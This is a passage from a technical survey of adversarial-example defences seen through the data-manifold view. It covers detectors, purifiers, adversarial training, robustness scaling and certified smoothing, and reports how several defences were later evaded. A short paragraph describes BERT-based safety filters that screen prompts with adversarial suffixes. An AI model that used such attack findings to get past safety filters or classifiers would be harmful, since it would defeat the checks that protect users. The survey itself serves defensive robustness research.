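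Training with random noise should have some of the same effect, which fits Kindermans and Staats's finding that attacks on their noise-trained network looked meaningful. But a readable gradient doesn't guarantee robustness. Shrinking the part of the gradient normal to the data manifold doesn't change the tangent part, and if the tangent part is large, a small step along the manifold can still change the label.

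## Can an input be detected as off the manifold, or moved back to it?

If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, as measurements on artificial images suggest, a detector could estimate each input's distance from the manifold and reject the distant ones. A purifier could instead move each input to the nearest point on the manifold, which should remove the perturbation, and pass the result to the classifier. Neither defence requires retraining the classifier, but both need a good model of the manifold.

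### Detection by local dimension

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried to recognise adversarial examples by the dimension of the data around them. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the input, and F′(r) its rate of change. The local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is the limit of

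r × F′(r) / F(r)

as r shrinks to zero. On an evenly populated k-dimensional manifold, F(r) is proportional to r^k, so the LID is k. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r1 to rn to the n nearest data points:

LID ≈ −1 / (average of log(ri/rn)).

For example, neighbours at distances of 1, 1.5, 1.8 and 2 give an estimate of 3.7. Distances of 1.8, 1.9, 1.95 and 2 give a higher estimate, 22, because nearly equal distances are typical of high-dimensional data.

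Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a higher LID because a perturbation can use all D dimensions, and because the neighbours of an adversarial example probably come from more than one class. Another reason to expect this follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose an input on a flat manifold has neighbours at distances of 1, 1.5, 1.8 and 2, and an attacker moves it straight off the manifold by 2. The distances become 2.24, 2.5, 2.69 and 2.83, and the LID estimate rises from 3.7 to 9.8. If the attacker moves it by 0.2 instead, the estimate rises by only 2%. The method can therefore detect a perturbation this way only if its length is comparable to the distances between neighbouring data points, and imperceptible changes to photographs are usually much shorter than that.

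Ma and colleagues trained a detector to separate adversarial images from normal images and images with random noise. For each input, it estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) in every layer of the network from the input's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images, then combines the estimates with logistic regression.

They scored the detector by AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random image of the other kinds. Against the strongest attack they tried, the AUC was 99.24% on MNIST, 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.60% on SVHN. A detector trained only on fast gradient sign examples still reached 93.32% against the strongest attack on CIFAR-10. However, on CIFAR-10 the estimates began to separate adversarial images from the rest only in the network's last, fully connected layers. The detector therefore measured how the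 network arranges images internally rather than their distance from the manifold of photographs.

Ma and colleagues also tested an attack that tried to lower the LID while fooling the classifier, but it failed every time against the full detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attributes this failure to the attack's search method. An input's nearest neighbours change as it moves, so the distances to its current neighbours don't reliably indicate which direction will lower the LID.

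An attacker can evade the detector without knowing anything about it. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial examples that the classifier labelled wrongly with high confidence, and the detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2% with changes of at most 0.015 per pixel value, about four brightness steps. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was also ineffective when the adversarial examples came from a different network.

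A likely explanation is that LID detected inputs close to the decision boundary. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image between two classes in the last layers, where its neighbours come from both. A high-confidence example is deep inside the wrong class's region, so its neighbours resemble those of any other input in that class. Ma and colleagues said they intended LID as a way to study adversarial examples rather than as a defence, and they left attacks with different confidence levels to future work.

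### Detection by variance and density

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already tested ten other detectors and found that an attacker who knew the detector could evade every one. Several were based on the geometry of the data.

One detection method used principal component analysis. Adversarial MNIST digits differed from normal ones in the directions with the least variance, as the off-manifold account predicts. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image, where pixels are almost always black in real digits but slightly brighter in adversarial ones. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no difference.

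A related defence gave the classifier only the directions with the most variance. For a small fully connected network on MNIST, keeping 25 of the 784 directions made the average successful perturbation nearly three times as long, but the network was still less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network. Carlini and Wagner found that projecting the digits onto the main directions did not make a convolutional network more robust.

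Another detector estimated how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an input in the last hidden layer, because adversarial examples were expected to fall in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples were in denser regions than the original images. The detector worked better on MNIST, where an attacker who knew about it had to increase the average l2 change from 2.05 to 3.81 to evade it, enough for people to begin to notice the change.

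Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from normal inputs. This fairly summarizes the results for the ten detectors, but only four of them measured anything like distance from the manifold, and those four used variance along straight axes or density in a hidden layer as rough substitutes. The results don't rule out that an exact model of the manifold would detect these examples.

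### Purification before diffusion models

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, combined detection with purification. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on normal images only. An autoencoder should reproduce an image on the manifold almost exactly and change one that is off it. MagNet therefore works as follows:

1. It rejects an input if the reconstruction is too far from it, or if the classifier's probabilities for the two differ too much.
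2. It replaces each remaining input with its reconstruction, which should be closer to the manifold.
3. It gives the reconstruction to the classifier.

Against attackers who did not know the defence's parameters, they reported over 99% accuracy on MNIST for nine of the ten attacks they tried. A fully informed attacker fooled the purifier every time. They therefore trained several autoencoders and picked one at random for each use, which raised accuracy from zero to 80% when the attacker couldn't predict the choice.

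This protection didn't last, because separately trained autoencoders make similar mistakes. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained their own autoencoders and made adversarial examples against them. These examples also fooled the defender's MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The average l2 change rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks that keep the l1 norm small could bypass MagNet even if the attacker didn't know it was there.

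*PixelDefend* (2017) purifies images with a PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates the probability of each of a pixel's 256 possible brightness values from the pixels before it. PixelDefend goes through the image one value at a time, replacing each with the most probable value within a fixed distance of it. If that distance equals the most the attacker can change any value, the allowed results always include the original photograph, but they also include images up to twice that distance from it. Choosing one value at a time also doesn't guarantee the most probable image overall.

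Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, carry out the projection more literally. They train a generator G that turns a short list of latent numbers z into an image, and treat everything it can produce as the manifold. To purify an input x, they start from ten random choices of z and take 200 gradient steps from each to reduce

‖G(z) − x‖².

The classifier then receives the best G(z) instead of x. Taking more steps made reconstructions of normal images more accurate, but too many reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack, because the generator began to reproduce parts of the perturbation. This shouldn't happen if the perturbation is entirely off the generator's manifold. Samangouei and colleagues also used the remaining distance ‖G(z) − x‖² as a detector, but it had trouble detecting small perturbations unless it also rejected many normal images.

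The next table compares the accuracy first reported for each defence with later results. The rows can't be compared with each other because the datasets and the attackers' limits differ.

| Defence | Test | First reported | Later evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST, attacker doesn't know the defence's parameters | over 99% for nine of ten attacks | about 1% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
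| Defense-GAN | MNIST, fully informed attacker | 92–99% | 55% |

The later figures for PixelDefend and Defense-GAN come from Athalye and colleagues, who studied nine defences from a single conference. Seven of the nine, including these two, relied on "obfuscated gradients", which means they made the gradient useless for an attacker's search without removing the adversarial examples. Samangouei and colleagues had listed the difficulty of following gradients through Defense-GAN's 200 steps as an advantage. Athalye and colleagues also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

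### Why a projection isn't enough

Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy overstates how well projection works. Athalye and colleagues searched among the generator's own outputs and, for every digit they tried, found one that looked like the original but was misclassified. These changes were only 1.46 times as long as those needed to fool the undefended classifier. A perfect projection would leave such an image unchanged, because it is already on the generator's manifold, so an ideal Defense-GAN would have 0% accuracy. The actual Defense-GAN often classified these images correctly because its imperfect search moved them elsewhere, so its remaining robustness came partly from projection errors.

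This fits the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, in which the protection from exact projection depends on the size of the smallest on-manifold change that fools the classifier. If that change is tiny, exact projection gives little protection.

A learned purifier can also fail to undo an attack, and even move the image further from the original. Carlini and Wagner tested APE-GAN, a network trained to map adversarial images back to the manifold in a single pass. The adversarial images were on average 4.3 from the originals, and the purified versions were 5.8 away. If the manifold were flat and the attack had moved the images straight off it, an exact projection would have returned them to where they started. But on a curved manifold, the nearest point to an image that has moved by 4.3 can be up to 8.6 from the original, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the projection was inaccurate.

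More generally, a purifier followed by a classifier is itself a classifier on the same D-dimensional input space, with its own decision regions. Suppose the original classifier withstands any change shorter than 1 to a purified image, and the purifier can stretch small changes fourfold in some directions. The combination is then guaranteed to withstand only changes shorter than 0.25. An attacker who takes both parts into account can look for the directions that the purifier stretches, which may differ from those that fool the classifier alone. The MagNet paper likewise describes a defended classifier as a new composite classifier, which must still have adversarial examples as long as it is imperfect.

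### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which replaces the projection with a diffusion model. It runs the model's noising process on the input up to a chosen time, and a later time adds more noise. It then runs the process in reverse, removing the noise in small steps, and classifies the result. The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, and the reverse process is meant to restore a realistic image.

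A simple model shows why the amount of noise matters. Suppose images follow a bell curve with standard deviation a along some direction, and the purifier adds noise with standard deviation s. On average, an ideal reverse process keeps a fraction

a² / (a² + s²)

of any displacement in that direction. Let a be 0.01 in a direction that is nearly normal to the manifold and 1 in a direction along it.

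| Noise s | Kept in the normal direction | Kept along the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 50% |

Half of an off-manifold perturbation survives at the lowest noise level. The highest level also removes half of what distinguishes one real image from another, and the purifier fills in the rest, perhaps turning a cat into a dog. The middle level works well here because the two directions differ so much in variance. Real images also vary by intermediate amounts in many directions, and no noise level separates those cleanly. If two classes differ only by a faint detail in a low-variance direction, the purifier erases that detail along with the attack. At every noise level, a displacement along the manifold survives about as well as the image's real content.

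Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reduced this to about 47% with an attack better suited to the purifier's many random steps. Athalye and colleagues listed roughly the same accuracy in 2018 for an adversarially trained network, which needs only one pass to classify an image.

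Even the 47% accuracy may depend heavily on randomness. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so an attacker has to find a perturbation that works for most draws. Accuracy was only 23.7% when Yuezhang and Wei attacked it with the random numbers fixed. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much randomness helps. The most effective of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested also relied on randomness. It switched off random units in the network and checked whether the prediction stayed the same, without using any model of the manifold. On CIFAR-10, it made the necessary perturbation about five times as long, but still invisible to people.

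## Can a classifier be made correct in a whole neighbourhood of the data?

A purifier leaves the classifier's decision regions unchanged and is meant to keep inputs out of the parts where the label is wrong. The alternative is to change the regions so that every input within epsilon of the data manifold gets the right label. These inputs make up the epsilon-tube around the manifold.

### Training on the worst input in each ball

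Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss on the training images. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace the loss on each image x with the largest loss anywhere within the budget:

minimise, over the weights, the average of [the maximum of loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ epsilon].

This is adversarial training. Each update has an inner and an outer part:

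1. Projected gradient descent searches for the perturbation δ that raises the current network's loss most.
2. The optimiser changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, which keeps its original label.

If the search finds a unique worst δ, the second step follows the correct gradient of the inner maximum. In practice the search finds a bad perturbation rather than the worst one, so training does not guarantee that the classifier is correct throughout the neighbourhood. Training is also slow, because ten search steps add ten forward and backward passes through the network to every update.

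Haldar and colleagues describe adversarial training as ordinary training on a dataset of adversarial examples. That dataset fills all D dimensions, so the gap between D and k disappears, and by their theory the off-manifold attacks should disappear too. But the network now has to learn a D-dimensional set, which they suggest is why adversarial training is so demanding.

### How much of the tube do the balls cover?

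Adversarial training constrains the network in balls around the training images, but the tube surrounds the whole manifold, including all the images nobody photographed. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare the two volumes. Let V_j be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in j dimensions. The balls around n training points have a total volume of at most

n × V_D × epsilon^D.

Each point on the manifold contributes a ball of radius epsilon in the D − k normal directions, so the tube has a volume of at least

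(volume of the manifold) × V_(D−k) × epsilon^(D−k),

provided that the manifold doesn't bend too sharply or come too close to itself. Dividing the first by the second, the balls cover at most this share of the tube:

n × epsilon^k / (volume of the manifold) × V_D / V_(D−k).

For a surface, k is 2 and the ratio V_D / V_(D−2) is exactly 2π/D. Suppose the data lie on a flat square of area 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and epsilon is 0.1. A grid of 64 training points is enough to put every point of the square within 0.1 of a training point. With 1,000 training points, the balls of radius 0.1 around them cross the plane of the square in discs whose total area is 31 times that of the square, yet the balls fill at most 2% of the tube. Filling the tube would take at least 49,000 points.

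The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional tube is close to its outer edge. A typical point in the tube is almost epsilon away from the square, so a ball of radius epsilon reaches it only if the ball's centre is almost directly underneath. By the same count of volumes, when k = 20, covering the tube takes about 10^25 times as many balls as covering the manifold.

The bound assumes that the balls have the same radius as the tube, and adversarial training can avoid it by using larger balls. With balls of radius 0.2, each training point also covers everything up to √(0.2² − 0.1²) = 0.17 to the side, at every height in the tube. A grid of 25 points then covers the whole tube, whatever D is. The classes have to be far enough apart to leave room for the larger balls. The bound also matters only if the network makes errors outside the balls, and a network that has learned to ignore a direction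 near 50,000 images will probably ignore it near a new one.

### What nearest-neighbour classifiers get for free

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use a nearest-neighbour classifier to show that the data requirement depends on the learning method. Let r be the shortest distance from the data to the decision axis. A point in the tube is then at least 2r − epsilon from every other class. If every point on the manifold has a training point of its own class within δ, the point in the tube has one within epsilon + δ. The classifier is therefore right throughout the tube as long as

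δ < 2(r − epsilon).

A method that guarantees the right label only within r of each training point needs δ ≤ r − epsilon, which is half as large. Halving the spacing requires many more training points in high dimensions. For two flat, parallel classes, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that this ball-based method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many, or about 1,000 times as many when k is 20. Neither requirement depends on D here, because the balls are larger than the tube.

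Nobody defends photograph classifiers this way, because nearest neighbours in pixel space classify CIFAR-10 with under 40% accuracy. The training photographs are much too far apart to meet the condition on δ. So the theorem shows that high codimension alone doesn't make enormous amounts of data necessary, but it doesn't provide a usable classifier.

### More data

Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, reach a similar conclusion using statistics instead of geometry. In their model, the two classes are bell-shaped clouds. In one version, each coordinate has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 × D^(1/4). For D = 3,072, that standard deviation is 3.7, so a single coordinate gives almost no information about the class.

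One labelled example, used directly as the weights of a linear classifier, is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The error rate is about one in 10,000, because the useful parts of the 3,072 coordinates add up while the noise mostly cancels. But the example's noise also increases the l1 norm of the weights, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can make the classifier wrong on about 98% of inputs. With the ideal weights, all +1 or −1, the classifier would remain correct on almost all inputs under the same attack.

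Averaging ten examples removes enough noise from the weights to make the classifier robust. At ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, one example still gives good ordinary accuracy, but reducing the noise to the same level takes seven times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this growth. The number of examples needed for robustness rises as √D, apart from a logarithmic factor, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy doesn't rise.

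The result depends on the type of data. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Robustness then needs no extra examples, because rounding every coordinate undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST, with its nearly black or white pixels, is closer to this second model, which may be why it is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10.

### Larger networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how large a network has to be. Suppose a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread out like points on a sphere of radius 1. By concentration of measure, the function's values then nearly all lie within about L/√D of their average. The argument goes as follows:

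1. Training labels contain some noise. The chance that one fixed function happens to match the noise at a given point is about e^(−D/L²).
2. For n points, the chance is about e^(−nD/L²).
3. A network with p adjustable weights can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so one of them can match the noise only if p is at least about nD/L².

Rearranging gives

L ≥ √(nD/p),

up to constants and logarithms. Fitting n labels takes only about n weights, but fitting them with a smooth function takes about n × D.

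For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the law requires about n × D = 150 million weights. WideResNet-28-10, a common choice, has 36 million. If photographs behave as if they had only 20 dimensions, the requirement falls to a million, which every modern network meets. Bubeck and Sellke also suggest replacing D with an effective dimension for real images. The required number of weights is therefore as uncertain as the intrinsic dimension. The law also makes an assumption about how the data are spread that photographs probably don't satisfy, and it doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise.

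Both predictions hold qualitatively in practice. The model tables in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, include families of networks that differ mainly in size or training data. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training method | Network | Approximate number of weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020), no extra data | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 57.14% |
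| The same, with extra data | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 65.87% |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) | PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 58.50% |
| The same | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% |
| The same | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 66.10% |

Extra images raised the robustness of a network of fixed size by nearly nine points, and multiplying the number of weights by 24 raised it by about eight. Ordinary accuracy in the last three rows rose by only 1.4 points, from 87.35% to 88.74%, so size helps robustness much more than it helps ordinary accuracy. Robustness rises gradually, with no visible threshold, so we can't determine from these results whether n × D or n × k is the right requirement.

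### Which perturbations should training use?

If off-manifold and on-manifold errors have different causes, training against them should have different effects. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on on-manifold adversarial examples, made either with a generative model or with known transformations such as rotation. They found that this improved ordinary accuracy on new data. The improvement makes sense because these examples are additional realistic, correctly labelled images, chosen for being difficult.

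Adversarial training makes image classifiers much more robust but less accurate. In language encoders such as BERT, which turn a text into vectors for a classifier, it adds less robustness but reduces accuracy little or not at all. In *Explaining the Role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference arises because perturbing an encoder's first layer produces mostly on-manifold examples, while perturbing an image produces mostly off-manifold ones.

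An earlier version by Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, describes the experiments. For each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension with the two-nearest-neighbour method and divided it by the layer's width. A low ratio means most directions lead off the manifold. They also measured how far adversarial examples were from a flat subspace fitted to the normal data. In the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, the ratio fell with depth and the adversarial examples moved further from the subspace. In three image classifiers and three text-generating models, including LLaMA-2-7b, the ratio rose with depth.

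They therefore propose perturbing whichever layer has the lowest ratio. For image classifiers, this is the first layer, and perturbing it is ordinary adversarial training. For BERT, it is the last layer. They froze everything before that layer and trained only what follows it. The table shows BERT's accuracy on news articles (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and business reviews (Yelp), averaged over three attacks that replace words in the text.

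| Dataset | No adversarial training | First layer perturbed | Last layer perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 34.2% | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| IMDB | 8.7% | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| Yelp | 8.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% |

Perturbing the last layer left BERT's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. It also improved safety filters, which are small classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests. On one set of harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes, a BERT filter's detection rate rose from 0% to 100%, though on another set it rose only from 26.4% to 51.6%.

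The evidence that on-manifold examples improve generalisation is weaker. Perturbing the first layer raised ordinary accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points in four of six cases, but lowered it by 0.9 and 1.4 points in the other two, both on Yelp.

The robustness gains are large, but the role of dimension is less certain. BERT's deepest layer also has the lowest ratio, so depth could explain why robustness rose steadily as Altinisik and colleagues perturbed later layers. However, they also report that perturbing the last layer isn't sufficient for every model, which is evidence that depth isn't the whole explanation.

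The rise in accuracy on Yelp from 8% to 76% is also odd, because only the final stage changed and the altered texts produce exactly the same internal vectors as before. Perhaps BERT's last decision boundary was badly tilted and the new one corrects this. Or perhaps the new classifier's scores guide word-replacement attacks less well, so the attacks miss errors that still exist. Testing the retrained classifier on the texts that fooled the original could show which explanation is right.

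The method uses less GPU time because the search no longer has to go back through the whole network. The size of the saving is unclear, since the preprint reports that the method needs 25–33% of the usual GPU time, while the published abstract reports a reduction of 25–33%.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, which is a reason not to concentrate on off-manifold examples alone. It approximated the manifold with a generative model and with the main directions of variance. But Kindermans and Staats, who knew their manifold exactly, found on-manifold attacks much weaker. Attacks restricted to an approximate manifold may still include some off-manifold change, so Kindermans and Staats's result deserves more weight for the drawings they studied. For photographs, training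 probably has to cover both kinds of example.

### How robust are the best networks now?

The network by Madry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In late 2020, the best network on RobustBench reached 65.87%. Much of the progress since then has come from generated training images and larger networks.

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted curves of how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images. They used the curves to choose a more efficient combination and reached about 74% robust accuracy, three points above the previous record. But the curves also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting far past 74% by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

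They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small test, they estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels. At 32 by 32 pixels, some photographs are so hard to make out that the standard budget of 8/255 is enough to change what people see. A network that keeps the old label for those images has the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues warned about, so a robust accuracy of 100% would be a bad sign.

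The current tables by Croce and colleagues list these as the most robust networks:

| Test | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, from Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

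Undefended networks score 0% on both CIFAR-10 tests and on ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the network in the last row looks a little more robust than it would at the CIFAR-10 budget.

Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stopped. Its newest network dates from 2024, according to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026). Bunzel also gives higher figures for a different pair of networks, 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, both made with a method called MeanSparse. Croce and colleagues list the same two at 73.10% and 58.92%. Their figures are probably better, because they are the lowest accuracies anyone has demonstrated, including with attacks designed for a particular network, whereas Bunzel's are for the standard AutoAttack.

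Croce and colleagues also limit the leaderboard to networks with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop when classifying an image. This excludes diffusion purification and Defense-GAN. The rule seems sensible, given what happened to the accuracy first reported for those defences.

Robustness reduces ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared robust networks with undefended ones of the same design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These averages include many older networks, and the loss can be smaller. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 95.19% ordinary accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

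A network that is correct near the data in one norm can also fail after larger, smoother changes. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average over many kinds of corruption, but it doesn't guarantee correct classification under fog, which moves an image far outside the neighbourhood used in training.

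### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training only ever produces networks that nobody has managed to fool. Randomised smoothing produces a proof, at least for l2 changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, classify many noisy copies and return the most common label. If that label has probability p among the noisy copies, and p is above one half, no change with an l2 length below

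R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ again turns p into a number of standard deviations.

To see why, suppose the label is "cat". The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and a share p of the cloud lies in the original classifier's cat region. When an attacker moves the input, the cloud moves with it. The share falls fastest if the cat region is everything on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves the input straight towards that boundary. The input then starts σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, and "cat" keeps its majority until the input reaches it. With a region of any other shape, the attacker has to move the input at least that far.

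The proof needs no assumptions about gradients, training or the manifold. The original classifier can misclassify thin regions beside every photograph, as long as random noise rarely lands in them, and Szegedy and colleagues found that it rarely does. The user can't compute p exactly, but can bound it with high confidence by sampling enough noisy copies.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. On ImageNet, an attacker who changes every coordinate by the same amount reaches this radius when each changes by 1.16/√150,528, or 0.76/255, which is less than one brightness step. On CIFAR-10, the same radius corresponds to a change of 5.3/255 per coordinate.

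The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about 167 times the guaranteed radius. A network must be trained on noisy images to classify them at all, and even then it loses accuracy. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images against l2 changes shorter than 0.5, which is 0.33/255 per coordinate if the change is spread evenly.

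If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. More samples would increase this radius only slightly. Certifying the leaderboard's 4/255 on ImageNet requires an l2 radius of 6.1, and therefore a σ of at least 1.6, even though pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

### The limit on certificates in high dimensions

A different kind of noise might suit l-infinity changes better, but in 2020 three groups proved that it can't help much.

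Blum and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, show that noise of any shape needs a variance of the order of D × epsilon² in nearly every pixel to certify an l-infinity radius of epsilon for all classifiers. The standard deviation therefore has to grow as √D, and eventually the noise drowns the picture. Yang and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, work out which noise suits which norm. They find that certificates based only on label probabilities become useless for l-infinity changes much larger than about 1/√D. Kumar and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent in each coordinate. For lp norms with p above 2, the largest radius it can certify shrinks as

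1 / D^(1/2 − 1/p),

which is 1/√D for l-infinity. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so other noise of this type can improve on it only by a constant factor.

These theorems concern what one can prove from the label probabilities at a single input. They allow for the worst possible original classifier, whose flat boundary runs diagonally across all the coordinates. A particular smoothed network might well resist much larger l-infinity changes, but the method cannot determine whether it does.

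The dependence on D is also less severe than it looks, for the reason Tanay and Griffin gave about the linear account. The guarantee per pixel shrinks as 1/√D only if σ stays fixed, and Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If someone enlarges a photograph from 32 to 224 pixels per side by copying pixels, each original pixel becomes 49 copies with independent noise, and averaging them cuts the noise by a factor of seven. So σ can be seven times as large for the same loss of information. The l2 radius then grows sevenfold, as √D does, and the guarantee per pixel stays the same. Real high-resolution photographs contain fine detail that the averaging would blur, so they should fall somewhere between this case and the case where σ stays fixed.

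### Certificates that use the shape of the data

Since the radius depends on how well the original classifier handles noisy inputs, removing the noise first is a good way to enlarge it. Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a trained denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier and smooth the two together. Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, use an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, with a single denoising step. They certified 71% of ImageNet test images at an l2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019.

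This method uses almost the same components as diffusion purification, but its claim is much safer because the proof holds for any denoiser. DiffPure relied on the diffusion model removing the attack, and better attacks later showed that it often didn't. Here, if the model has learned the manifold incorrectly, more noisy copies get the wrong label, p falls, and the method certifies a smaller radius or none. But a radius of 0.5 is still far smaller than the l2 length of 6.1 that the leaderboard's ImageNet budget allows.

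Smoothing with the same noise everywhere also guarantees the same radius in every direction, although many directions lead off the data and shouldn't matter. Pal and colleagues, who showed that robust classifiers require localised classes, construct a certificate that takes advantage of this when the data lie on several low-dimensional flat subspaces. Their classifier describes an input as a combination of a few training points and predicts from their labels. The certificate covers the set of inputs described by the same training points, which is a flat-sided region rather than a ball.

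The set is unbounded in some directions. If a change is perpendicular to every training point, it doesn't alter the input's inner product with any of them, so the prediction stays the same however large the change is. In the earlier example, where only the first coordinate varies and the rest are zero, an attacker could change all the unused coordinates by any amount without affecting the prediction. A smoothed classifier would still give a finite radius in those directions.

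Photographs don't lie exactly on a few flat subspaces. CIFAR-10 images also vary slightly in directions outside any such subspace, and 50,000 slightly noisy photographs will together have some component in every one of the 3,072 directions. No change to an image is then perpendicular to all the training points, so no direction is completely free. Freeing some directions would require setting the components with little variance to zero before classifying, which discards any real signal in them.
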